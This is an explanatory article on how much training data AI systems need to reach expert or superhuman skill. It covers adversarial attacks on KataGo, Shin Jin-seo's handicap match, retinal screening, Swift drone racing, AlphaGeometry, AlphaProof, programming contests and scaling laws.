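| Program under attack | Attack | Simulations per move by the program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
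| KataGo, 2022 | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | final cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer Go program | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

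The adversaries had different amounts of training, so their win rates don't show a steady trend. The defences made attacks require more computation, and most of the later adversaries won less often than the original. But each defended program still lost many games to at least one new adversary.

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one in return, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. One of the adversary's lost groups then survives, and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that this rule forbids. The attack was less effective when KataGo searched more. Pelrine used it to beat KataGo running only one simulation per move, but according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it is difficult for people to learn the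 precision needed against deeper search.

To defend KataGo, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training it and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. KataGo learned to beat all the earlier adversaries but not the last one. A separate adversary from outside the nine rounds won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations. Training that adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training the defended KataGo. It won only 4% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations, so the defence gave some protection.

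A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested why this protection is incomplete. Rings vary in size, in how firmly their stones connect, and in whether the stones inside them can survive, and these features combine in a huge number of ways. An adversary needs to find only one combination that KataGo mishandles. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, which suggests that KataGo learned particular cases but not the general idea that connects them.

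Wu had proposed that KataGo's convolutional network might assess a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a transformer through self-play. They estimate that it reached top human level with enough search, but it had the same weakness, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. They suspect self-play, since a program that never builds such rings against itself gets little practice with them.

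The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers have since released a transformer of their own, which AI Sensei, an online service for analysing games, describes as significantly stronger. Greater strength will not necessarily remove the weakness, because the KataGo of 2022 had it despite already being far stronger than people in ordinary games.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

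*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from these results that Go programs aren't superhuman. A strong human player who knows the trick can beat them, and they lose in positions that even a weak player could handle. On this view, a program that wins nearly every ordinary game still isn't superhuman if a person can choose to play a different kind of game and win.

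Wang and Tseng and their colleagues share the opposing view that KataGo is superhuman on average but performs poorly in the worst case. Defenders of this view can add that the test was harsher than any a human champion faces. The adversary played for thousands of GPU-days against a fixed version of KataGo that could not learn from its losses, whereas a person who lost a ring of stones would be more careful in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving programs a similar defense by continuing to update them while an attacker is learning.

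But the programs people use are usually frozen, and Pelrine needed only game records to beat one. The 2022 version of KataGo was therefore superhuman against people playing ordinary Go, but not against an expert who had learned the attack. Users can mostly rely on its average strength when analysing a professional game, but anyone betting money that it will beat every challenger needs to know how it plays in the worst case.

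### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Handicap games can show how much stronger a program is than people even when it wins nearly every game on equal terms, because the handicap gives the person a realistic chance of winning. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two of his stones already on the board, an advantage of about 18 points.

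International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the results:

| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Shin resigned | 245 |
| July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds for every move. It also could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that KataGo could still examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, far more than the 4,096 simulations in many of the adversarial tests.

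Shin prepared for at least a month, but he doesn't appear to have used a cyclic attack. Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his 18 points. KataGo upset this plan in the first game with an unusual second move. In the second game, Shin followed a long standard sequence that settled a quarter of the board early and left KataGo less room to complicate the game.

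The result surprised many people. The Korea Times reported that some analysts had thought Shin might need six stones, and that many experts would have counted a single win as a success. Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

Three games are too few to establish that two stones are the right handicap. Two equal players would each have a 50% chance of winning at least two of three. Shin's win rate with two stones has one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds of about 14% and 98%. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with this handicap.

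The match doesn't suggest that Shin could win without a handicap. In the two games he won, his lead shrank from about 18 points to 4.5 and 11.5, so KataGo gained roughly 14 and 7 points on him during play. Gains of that size would normally win an even game. The comparison is rough, because a player who is ahead may give up points for safety, and Shin observed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. But Shin himself said before the match that people currently can't beat such programs in even games, and that three stones would give him the advantage.

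The standard set by the best human player also changes over time. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, believed that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if people hadn't spent the previous ten years learning from programs.

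## Expert tasks beyond board and video games: eye disease, drone racing, proofs and programming

The rules of Go determine who has won, but much expert work has no such clear result. When a doctor examines a photograph of an eye, the best available answer may be what other doctors would conclude. In other tasks, a computer can easily check an answer, but practice takes a lot of time or money, or nobody has written down enough problems to practise on.

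### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors screen for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, with photographs. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to find patients who need to see a specialist because their photographs show at least moderate retinopathy or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina.

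The researchers, many of them at Google, collected 128,175 images from the United States and India and paid 54 eye doctors and senior trainees to grade them. Between three and seven people graded each image. The average grader judged 9,774 images, for a total of about 530,000 judgements. The network had already learned to classify everyday objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and this pretraining improved its results.

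For each image, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the program refers the patient if the number exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of images with referable disease that the program flags, and specificity is the share of images without it that the program does not flag. The researchers tested two thresholds on two new collections of images.

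| Threshold | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | United States | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| High | France | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Low | United States | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Low | France | 96.1% | 93.9% |

In the American collection, 7.8% of the images showed referable disease. Among 1,000 images from that collection, the program with the low threshold would find 76 of the 78 cases and raise about 61 false alarms. The low threshold suits screening, where a missed case is worse than an unnecessary appointment.

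The high threshold roughly matches the specificity of the doctors who graded the training images, so the program performed at about expert level. The test could hardly have shown more than that, because its correct answers were the majority votes of seven or eight eye doctors, and any disagreement with the majority counted as the program's error. The doctors often disagreed among themselves. When a majority in the American collection judged an image referable, an average of 78% of the doctors agreed, and all eight agreed on only 20% of these images. A program trained on many doctors' judgements may well be more accurate than a typical one of them, as a chess model can outplay the players it imitates, but showing that it is more accurate than the whole panel would require more reliable correct answers than the panel's votes.

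Gulshan and colleagues also trained new networks on random subsets of 208 to 103,698 images and compared their specificity at 97% sensitivity. Performance stopped improving at around 60,000 images, of which about 17,000 showed referable disease. Another system, later validated in Singapore's national screening programme, learned to detect the disease from a similar number of images (76,370).

The curve applies only to more images of the same kind. The researchers thought that images from new clinics might still have helped by adding variety. Some of the remaining errors may come from disagreement between doctors, which more images would not remove.

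In a second experiment, they varied the number of grades per image. Training on one grade per image worked about as well as training on all of them. Each additional grade did help, however, in the separate set of images used to decide when to stop training and to measure performance. This makes sense, because a doctor's occasional mistakes partly cancel out over tens of thousands of training images, whereas a wrong grade in the test set makes a good network look worse than it is. Perhaps 60,000 judgements, about a ninth of the total, could have trained a similar network, although the researchers didn't try reducing the number of images and the grades per image at the same time.

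Screening in a clinic is harder than grading clear photographs. The doctors judged that 1,158 of the 9,946 American images weren't fully gradable, and the table excludes them. When the program also had to refer patients with unusable images, its specificity at the low threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. It can also miss eye diseases that it never learned to recognise, so it doesn't replace a full examination. Still, in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised another such program, IDx-DR, to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the images.

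### Racing a real drone

In drone racing, pilots fly small quadcopters through a series of gates at more than 100 km/h, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. A stopwatch measures who is faster, so nobody has to label data. But an AI system can't crash a real drone thousands of times while it learns.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, solved this by training almost entirely in a simulator. Their drone, Swift, estimates its position from its camera and motion sensors, using a network that detects the corners of the gates. A second, small network turns the estimate into flight commands. Only this second network was trained with reinforcement learning. It received shaped rewards for getting closer to the next gate, keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and a penalty for crashing.

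A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. If each step represents a hundredth of a second, which is the interval between the real drone's motion estimates, the total is about 12 days of flying.

The simulator was imperfect, however. Real air pushes the drone in ways that the simulator's equations miss, and at high speed the camera image blurs, which makes the position estimates drift. The researchers therefore flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds while an external camera system recorded its exact position. From these flights they built two models of the simulator's errors:

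- The errors in the drone's position estimates were partly random, so the first model generates new sequences of errors that resemble the recorded ones.
- The errors in the drone's motion were mostly repeatable, so the second model predicts them from the five most similar moments in the recording.

They added both to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps.

In simulated tests with realistic errors, three other methods that lacked this correction couldn't finish a single lap. Those methods got further when Kaufmann and colleagues gave them predictions of the position errors too, but only Swift reliably completed the track. Repeating the whole procedure with new flights changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, while the difference between Swift and the human pilots was 0.16 seconds. More flying of the same kind would therefore have helped little.

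Swift also relied on real data beyond those fifty seconds. The simulator's model of air resistance came from earlier flights on the same track, and the network that finds the gates needed its own training images. The corrections also applied to only one drone on one track. The human pilots had a week to practise on that track, but they already had skills from many others.

According to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, the races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta, a two-time winner of an international cup, and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, the Swiss champion. Its fastest race was half a second faster than the best human one.

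A pilot no better than these three would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the score alone doesn't show that Swift was better. The lap times are stronger evidence of its speed. Across hundreds of laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent, partly because the human pilots sometimes chose to fly more slowly. Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent's position, so it took the same risks whether ahead or behind, while a person with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash.

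The two sides also had different equipment. Swift used motion sensors to measure its acceleration and reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot. But its camera took 30 images per second, a quarter as many as the pilots' cameras.

Swift was much less adaptable than its opponents. Human pilots could keep racing after a crash if their drone still flew, but Swift had never practised this. It could also fail if a change in lighting made the track look unfamiliar. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training the gate detector and the error model under more varied conditions, which would require more real data. Swift was therefore champion-level on a track it had prepared for, but the evidence doesn't show that it was superhuman at drone racing in general. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat former human champions in a knockout competition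 in Abu Dhabi.

### Geometry problems made by a computer

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high-school students. Its problems ask for proofs, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Translating an ordinary proof into such a language takes a lot of work, so there are few formal proofs for AI systems to learn from.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from problems that a computer generated. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it combines a language model with a deduction engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry to derive every fact it can from a figure. Many proofs also need an auxiliary construction, such as a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.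 The engine fails on the original triangle. If the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, and the engine can prove that their angles match. If one construction isn't enough, the model adds another and the engine runs again.

To teach the model which constructions to suggest, the researchers worked backwards from finished proofs:

1. They generated almost a billion random sets of starting conditions for a figure.
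2. The engine derived all the facts it could from each.
3. For each fact, the program traced which of the starting conditions its proof had used.
4. If the proof used a point that the fact itself didn't depend on, the program removed that point from the problem and made it a step in the proof.

Every problem has a known solution because the program finds the proof first and writes the problem afterwards. After removing duplicates, the researchers had more than 100 million problems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained auxiliary constructions. None of them matched a problem in the researchers' test set of 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards.

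*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) later tested how much of this a computer could do without learning. Sinha and colleagues combined Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, with classical deduction methods on an ordinary laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. The table includes their results and average scores for human medallists, taken from *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025).

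| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry with 20% of its training data | 21 |
| Wu's method with classical deduction, no learning | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | 27 |

The first 20 million or so synthetic proofs let AlphaGeometry solve seven problems that the engine couldn't solve alone, and the other 80 million added four more. The 91 million proofs without constructions also helped. When Trinh and colleagues trained the model only on the 9 million with constructions, it solved 21 problems. But learning seems to contribute less when AlphaGeometry is compared with the 21 problems solved on the laptop than when it is compared with the engine alone.

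AlphaGeometry2 used about 300 million synthetic theorems, with larger figures and longer proofs than its predecessor's. Half of them contained auxiliary constructions, up from 9%. It solved 42 of 50 problems taken from all the IMO geometry problems of 2000 to 2024, while the average gold medallist would have solved 40.9. After only 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, one of its language models could already solve 27 problems with the engine's help, compared with 16 for the engine alone. The score of 42 also depended on combining several models and search methods.

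Chervonyi and colleagues also tested how the language model should choose its suggestions, using 26 problems that required constructions. When the model gave only its most probable answer and the program did no further search, it solved two. With 32 varied suggestions per problem, drawn at temperature 1, it solved nine. The engine rejects every suggestion that doesn't lead to a proof, so one good suggestion among the 32 is enough. The chess models that imitated amateur players did better at low temperature, but nothing checked their moves.

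Geometry experts and former medallists thought that many of AlphaGeometry2's solutions showed superhuman creativity, but their judgement doesn't measure the program's strength. The human figures are averages for gold medallists, calculated from partial marks, and the best contestants do better. People translated the problems into the program's language. When the researchers had Google's Gemini do it instead, it succeeded with 33 of 44 problems. Six of the 50 problems couldn't be expressed in the language, for example because they involved inequalities.

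### AlphaProof and the proof checker

AlphaGeometry's method needs an engine that can derive large numbers of interesting facts automatically, and most of mathematics has no such engine. For algebra and number theory, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which works in Lean, a formal language whose software checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the team used a version of Gemini to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the later scientific paper, gives a figure of 80 million formal statements. The larger number presumably includes many versions of the same problem.

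The problems AlphaProof trains on come without solutions. It starts from a pretrained language model and searches for a proof of each statement, or for a proof that it is false. If Lean accepts a proof, AlphaProof trains on it, which makes similar steps more likely in the next search. Because Lean checks the proofs, nobody has to read them, whereas a doctor had to judge every retinal image. Even a bad translation of a problem can be useful, because a statement whose meaning differs from the original is still either provable or not.

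The method resembles self-play, but AlphaProof has no opponent that improves along with it. If every problem is too hard, Lean never accepts a proof and the program has nothing to learn from. The collection therefore needs problems of many difficulties, so the program can start with easy ones and work up to harder ones.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry2 solved one. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants received. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants solved. But the conditions favoured the programs. Students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs took up to three days for some problems. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand, because Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement but not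 that the statement matches the original question.

AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. Its training data therefore includes practice problems made for the contest as well as the 80 million statements. A student could also try simpler versions of a problem, but only within the time limit.

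### Programming contests

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof were narrow programs, and general models at first did badly on the same problems. Chervonyi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 geometry problems. General models have since beaten the best people at competitive programming, where a computer can also check answers by running each program on test cases.

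The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring twelve of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan each year. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that compute exact answers efficiently. In the heuristic division, they try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended task with no known perfect solution.

In 2025, an OpenAI model led the heuristic final for most of its ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

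In 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic task meant to suit people, but Psyho guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. He stressed that this was hard to estimate.

The algorithm final lasted seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that the system solved all five problems, including two that no human contestant solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. The system had no internet access. After two hours, it had made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems, and it solved the first of them after about three hours.

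These are large margins over some of the strongest possible opponents, so they are better evidence of superhuman skill than Swift's 15 wins in 25 races. But they come from one heuristic task and five algorithm problems. OpenAI also sponsored the event and used extra software to let the model do more computation during the contest. An earlier result from the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest also supports the claim, since OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems, which would have put them first.

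OpenAI hasn't disclosed what data the AtCoder system learned from, including the number of programming problems, the number of attempts at each, and the number of human solutions in its pretraining data. Reasoning models like this one typically start with broad pretraining and then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In programming, such training could work much as it does for AlphaProof, with test cases instead of Lean checking the answers. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said only that the AtCoder system was comparable to GPT-5.6, a general model the company was about to release.

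The Decoder noted that OpenAI has stressed it didn't train its systems specifically for each contest. The models may still have practised competitive programming, since a general collection of training problems could include thousands from earlier contests. Minaiev said that in tests on past competitions the system usually solved everything in under an hour, but some of those problems or their solutions may have been in its training data. The 2026 problems were new, so the system couldn't have memorised their solutions, although it may have practised on many similar ones.

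## What determines how much data a task needs

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what its AtCoder system trained on, but the developers of many other systems have published how much data they used. The table lists eleven of these systems.

| Task and system | Source of data | Task samples | Pretraining | Feedback per sample | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo's imitation network | human games | 30 million positions from 160,000 games | none | the expert's move | strong amateur |
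| Go, KataGo | self-play | 1 to 2.5 million games | none | result, ownership, search probabilities | superhuman in ordinary play |
| Chess, AlphaZero | self-play | 19 million games to pass Stockfish | none | result, search probabilities | superhuman |
| Chess, ChessBench model | engine labels | 15.3 billion labels | none | one of 128 value intervals | expert |
| Stratego, Ataraxos | self-play | 163 million games | none | result | superhuman |
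| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | self-play | about 16 trillion steps | none | shaped rewards | beat the champions under restricted rules |
| 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 | its own play | 100,000 steps per game | none | points, next screen | above a games tester in 15 games |
| Geolocation, PIGEON | Street View | 400,000 images from 100,000 locations | 400 million captioned images | map cell, distance | expert |
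| Diabetic retinopathy | graded photographs | about 60,000 images | over a million labelled photographs | doctors' grades | expert |
| Drone racing, Swift | simulator | 120 million steps, plus 50 seconds of real flight | none | reward at every step | champion level on one track |
| Geometry, AlphaGeometry | computer-generated problems | 100 million proofs | none | complete proof | between silver and gold medallists |

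Ranking the rows by task samples would make no sense, because a proof, a game and a simulator step are different amounts of data. Even games differ greatly in length. Ataraxos's Stratego games averaged about 1,300 steps, while a game of Go takes some 200 moves. Some entries give the amount a system needed to reach its level, and others cover the whole training run. The pretraining column mixes different kinds of image, and the standards in the last column range from a games tester to a world champion. The sources and the feedback are easier to compare, and they explain some of the differences in the counts.

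### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data. For many tasks it roughly follows a power law:

error = A × N^(−α) + floor

Here N is the number of samples, and the floor is the error that remains however much data the learner gets. A sets the size of the error above the floor, and α sets how steeply that error falls as N grows. At α = 0.3, ten times the data multiplies the error above the floor by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. At α = 0.1, ten times the data still leaves 79% of that error, and halving it takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times the data. If the total error is 10% and the floor is 4%, halving the error above the floor only brings the total down to 7%.

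*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured these curves by training networks on subsets of the data, each about twice the size of the one before. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's exponents and ignores the floor.

| Task | Measure of error | α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | correct class not among the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
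| Image classification | correct class not the top guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy loss | 0.066 | 40,000 times |

The figures for text are probably too optimistic, because nobody can predict every next word and the loss must level off eventually. The two image rows come from the same networks and photographs, so α depends on what counts as an error as well as on the task. Most earlier theory predicted an α of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues couldn't explain why the curves for real tasks were flatter.

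Better network designs lowered A but left α almost unchanged. Lowering A can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed, especially when the curve is flat. A design that cuts the error by a fifth has the same effect as using about twice as much data at α = 0.3, and more than nine times as much at α = 0.1.

The power law doesn't hold for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, the image networks did little better than guessing, so a small trial could make a task look hopeless when it only needs more data. A small network can also stop improving while there is still more data to train on. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) extended this work by relating the error to both the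 amount of data and the size of the network.

### Scaling in board games

Go and chess programs have no natural error rate, so researchers plot their Elo ratings, usually against computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so researchers can make the task harder without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and compared the best with a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

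Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about 7, so the six steps from the smallest board to the largest multiplied it by 7^6, or about 120,000. On any one board, ten times the computation added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Performance curves from the small boards accurately predicted those for the larger ones.

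The number of samples seems to have grown much less than the computation. Jones capped training at 400 million samples on the smallest board and 2 billion on the largest, a fivefold increase, while the cap on computation rose 100,000-fold. Most of the extra computation went into larger networks. These caps came from preliminary runs and don't measure the minimum needed, but they suggest that a harder game can need far more computation without a comparable increase in data.

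Jones also varied the amount of search during play. On the 9-by-9 board, a program with ten times the training could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. A developer who can't run more training games can therefore make up some of the difference in strength by searching more in each match.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, a game where players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, ten times the computation added about 220 Elo points, less than half the gain in Hex. They don't know why, but the difference might come from the games or the networks.

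They also found that the best network size grew as computation to the power of about 0.62. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 4.2 times as large and trains on about 2.4 times as many positions. Larger networks reached higher ratings from the same number of positions. By this trend, AlphaZero's network was far too small for the computation used to train it, but the trend comes from two much simpler games, so it is weak evidence about chess and Go.

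In single-player games, the score may rise quickly at one stage and slowly at another without any corresponding change in skill. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore measured performance, I, as the least computation that any network of the same type needs to reach the same score. With this measure, they found that

I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^a + (Ec/E)^b

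where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment steps, and the other letters are constants for each task. The first term on the right shrinks as the network grows, and the other as it gets more experience. If the network is much too small, the first term dominates and extra experience barely helps.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small training runs to accurately predict the results of runs with up to 100 times the computation in the shooting game StarPilot and the survival game Craftax. But a developer has to do small runs for each new task, because the constants in its scaling law aren't known in advance. These constants depend on several properties of the task and its data.

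### Information per label

A label with K equally likely values carries log2(K) bits of information.

| Label | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 2 | 1 bit |
| Value interval in ChessBench | 128 | 7 bits |
| First move in Go | 361 | 8.5 bits |
| PIGEON's map cell | 2,203 | 11.1 bits |

Labels carry less information when some values are much more common than others. About 7.8% of the American test images for diabetic retinopathy showed disease that required a referral, so a yes-or-no label carried about 0.4 bits on average. A good network also learns less from labels than a bad one, because it can already predict most of them.

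Richer labels help, but not in proportion to the number of bits they add. KataGo's ownership labels add 361 values to each game's single result, yet predicting ownership and score made training only 1.65 times as fast. Many of those values add little information because neighbouring points usually belong to the same player and the owners of many points are easy to predict.

The bit count also leaves out search, which uses computation to produce more informative training targets. The results of ChessBench's 10 million games contain at most 16 million bits, counting draws. Ruoss and colleagues ran the Stockfish engine on the same games for the equivalent of 24 years, producing 15.3 billion labels with up to 107 billion bits. AlphaZero's search also produces more informative targets during self-play.

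The rules of chess already determine the value of every position, so search and self-play strictly add no information about the game. A learner with unlimited computation could work out every value without playing. But no calculation can find the coordinates of a photographed road that resembles nothing in the training data. Counting bits is therefore a better guide for tasks that require facts about the world than for games with known rules.

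### Late and rare rewards

A learner can't easily tell which action earned a reward that comes much later. Hilton and colleagues isolated this effect with a task in which a program classified a handwritten digit at each step and immediately received 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then made the training procedure also credit each answer with later rewards, over a horizon of h steps. Those rewards acted as noise because they depended only on later digits.

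They varied h from 1 to 256 and counted the steps needed to reach 99% accuracy. The results roughly followed the formula that their theory predicted, though less closely for short horizons and large networks:

samples = a + b × h

The constant a is the part of the data requirement that doesn't depend on the horizon. If a is 100,000 and b is 1,000, extending the horizon from 1 step to 10 raises the requirement only from 101,000 to 110,000 samples. Extending it from 1,000 steps to 10,000 raises the requirement from 1.1 million to 10.1 million, so at long horizons it grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

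The same researchers found that a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on one-on-one Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of 1. The horizon could explain part of this difference, but the tasks differ in many other ways. In the digit task, for example, the program never had to search for a reward.

Rare rewards can require much more data than late ones. If there are three possible actions at each of ten steps and only one sequence earns a reward, a program that acts at random will succeed on average once in 59,049 (3^10) attempts. Each additional step makes success three times rarer. Straka's Generals.io agent avoided this problem by starting with games in which the two generals were close together.

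### Hidden information and chance

Luck makes a game's result weaker evidence about the moves that led to it. If one move wins 51% of the time and another wins 50%, it takes about 20,000 games with each move before the difference is twice its standard error.

Hidden information can have the same effect in a game without dice. Sokota and colleagues point out that strong Stratego players have to randomise a lot, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess. The program also has to learn how often to make each move.

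How much extra data this requires is unclear. Ataraxos played about 40 times as many games as KataGo did in its 19-day run, but KataGo searched during training and Ataraxos didn't. Chance alone needn't require a lot more data, since TD-Gammon came close to the best backgammon players after 1.5 million games. The training method can matter just as much. DeepNash played with the same hidden pieces as Ataraxos and used about 30 times as many games without reaching the same level.

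### Variety and wrong labels

A large dataset can still contain few examples of the situations that matter. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) ranked the positions in self-play games by how often they occurred. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the nth most common position occurring about 1/n times as often as the most common one. Random play produces a similar pattern, because all games start from the same position and then branch.

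The networks predicted results best in the most common positions, which is surprising because those positions come early in the game and are the hardest for a conventional solver. How often a position appeared in training apparently mattered more than how difficult it was. If so, a program needs much of its data just to include rare positions often enough, and removing duplicates can help without adding games, as it did for Ruoss and colleagues' chess model.

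An unusual distribution of positions may also explain why larger networks sometimes do worse. In checkers and the African board game Oware, Neumann and Gros's programs improved with network size up to a point and then became weaker. Many different matches lead to the same few endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The largest networks predicted these late positions better but did worse on the more important early ones. This explanation fits the data, but Neumann and Gros present it as a proposal. The decline wasn't simply the limit of perfect play, because Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

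Wrong labels reduce the value of each example. If a balanced yes-or-no label is wrong at random with probability q, it carries

1 + q log2(q) + (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

bits. With 10% of labels wrong, this is 0.53 bits, so it takes nearly twice as many labels to supply the same information. With 30% wrong, it is 0.12 bits, and the factor is about eight.

More data can make up for random errors, such as a doctor's occasional slips, but not for errors that the labellers share. Hestness and colleagues expect mislabelled samples to contribute to the floor of a learning curve, which is the error that more data cannot remove. They confirmed such a floor only in toy problems, because none of their real tasks had reached one.

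### Prior knowledge and the simulator

Prior knowledge saves the most data when random behaviour almost never succeeds. In the ten-step example above, a pretrained program that chose the right action 80% of the time at each step would succeed in about 11% of its attempts (0.8^10), while a program acting at random would succeed in one in 59,049. Pretraining can also supply most of the skill in advance, as it did for the small geolocation model that made nearly all its progress from training on 200 locations.

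Hilton and colleagues' rough comparisons with people support this. They estimated that even an infinitely large network would need about 10,000 times as much play as a person to learn StarPilot, but only 100 to 1,000 times as much to reach a certain level at Dota 2. In StarPilot the network must learn to recognise objects on the screen, which people can already do, while the Dota 2 program receives the state of the game as numbers.

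A simulator's speed limits how many samples a developer can generate, and its accuracy limits how useful those samples are for the real task. Swift's developers, for example, had to correct their simulator with a short recording of real flight.

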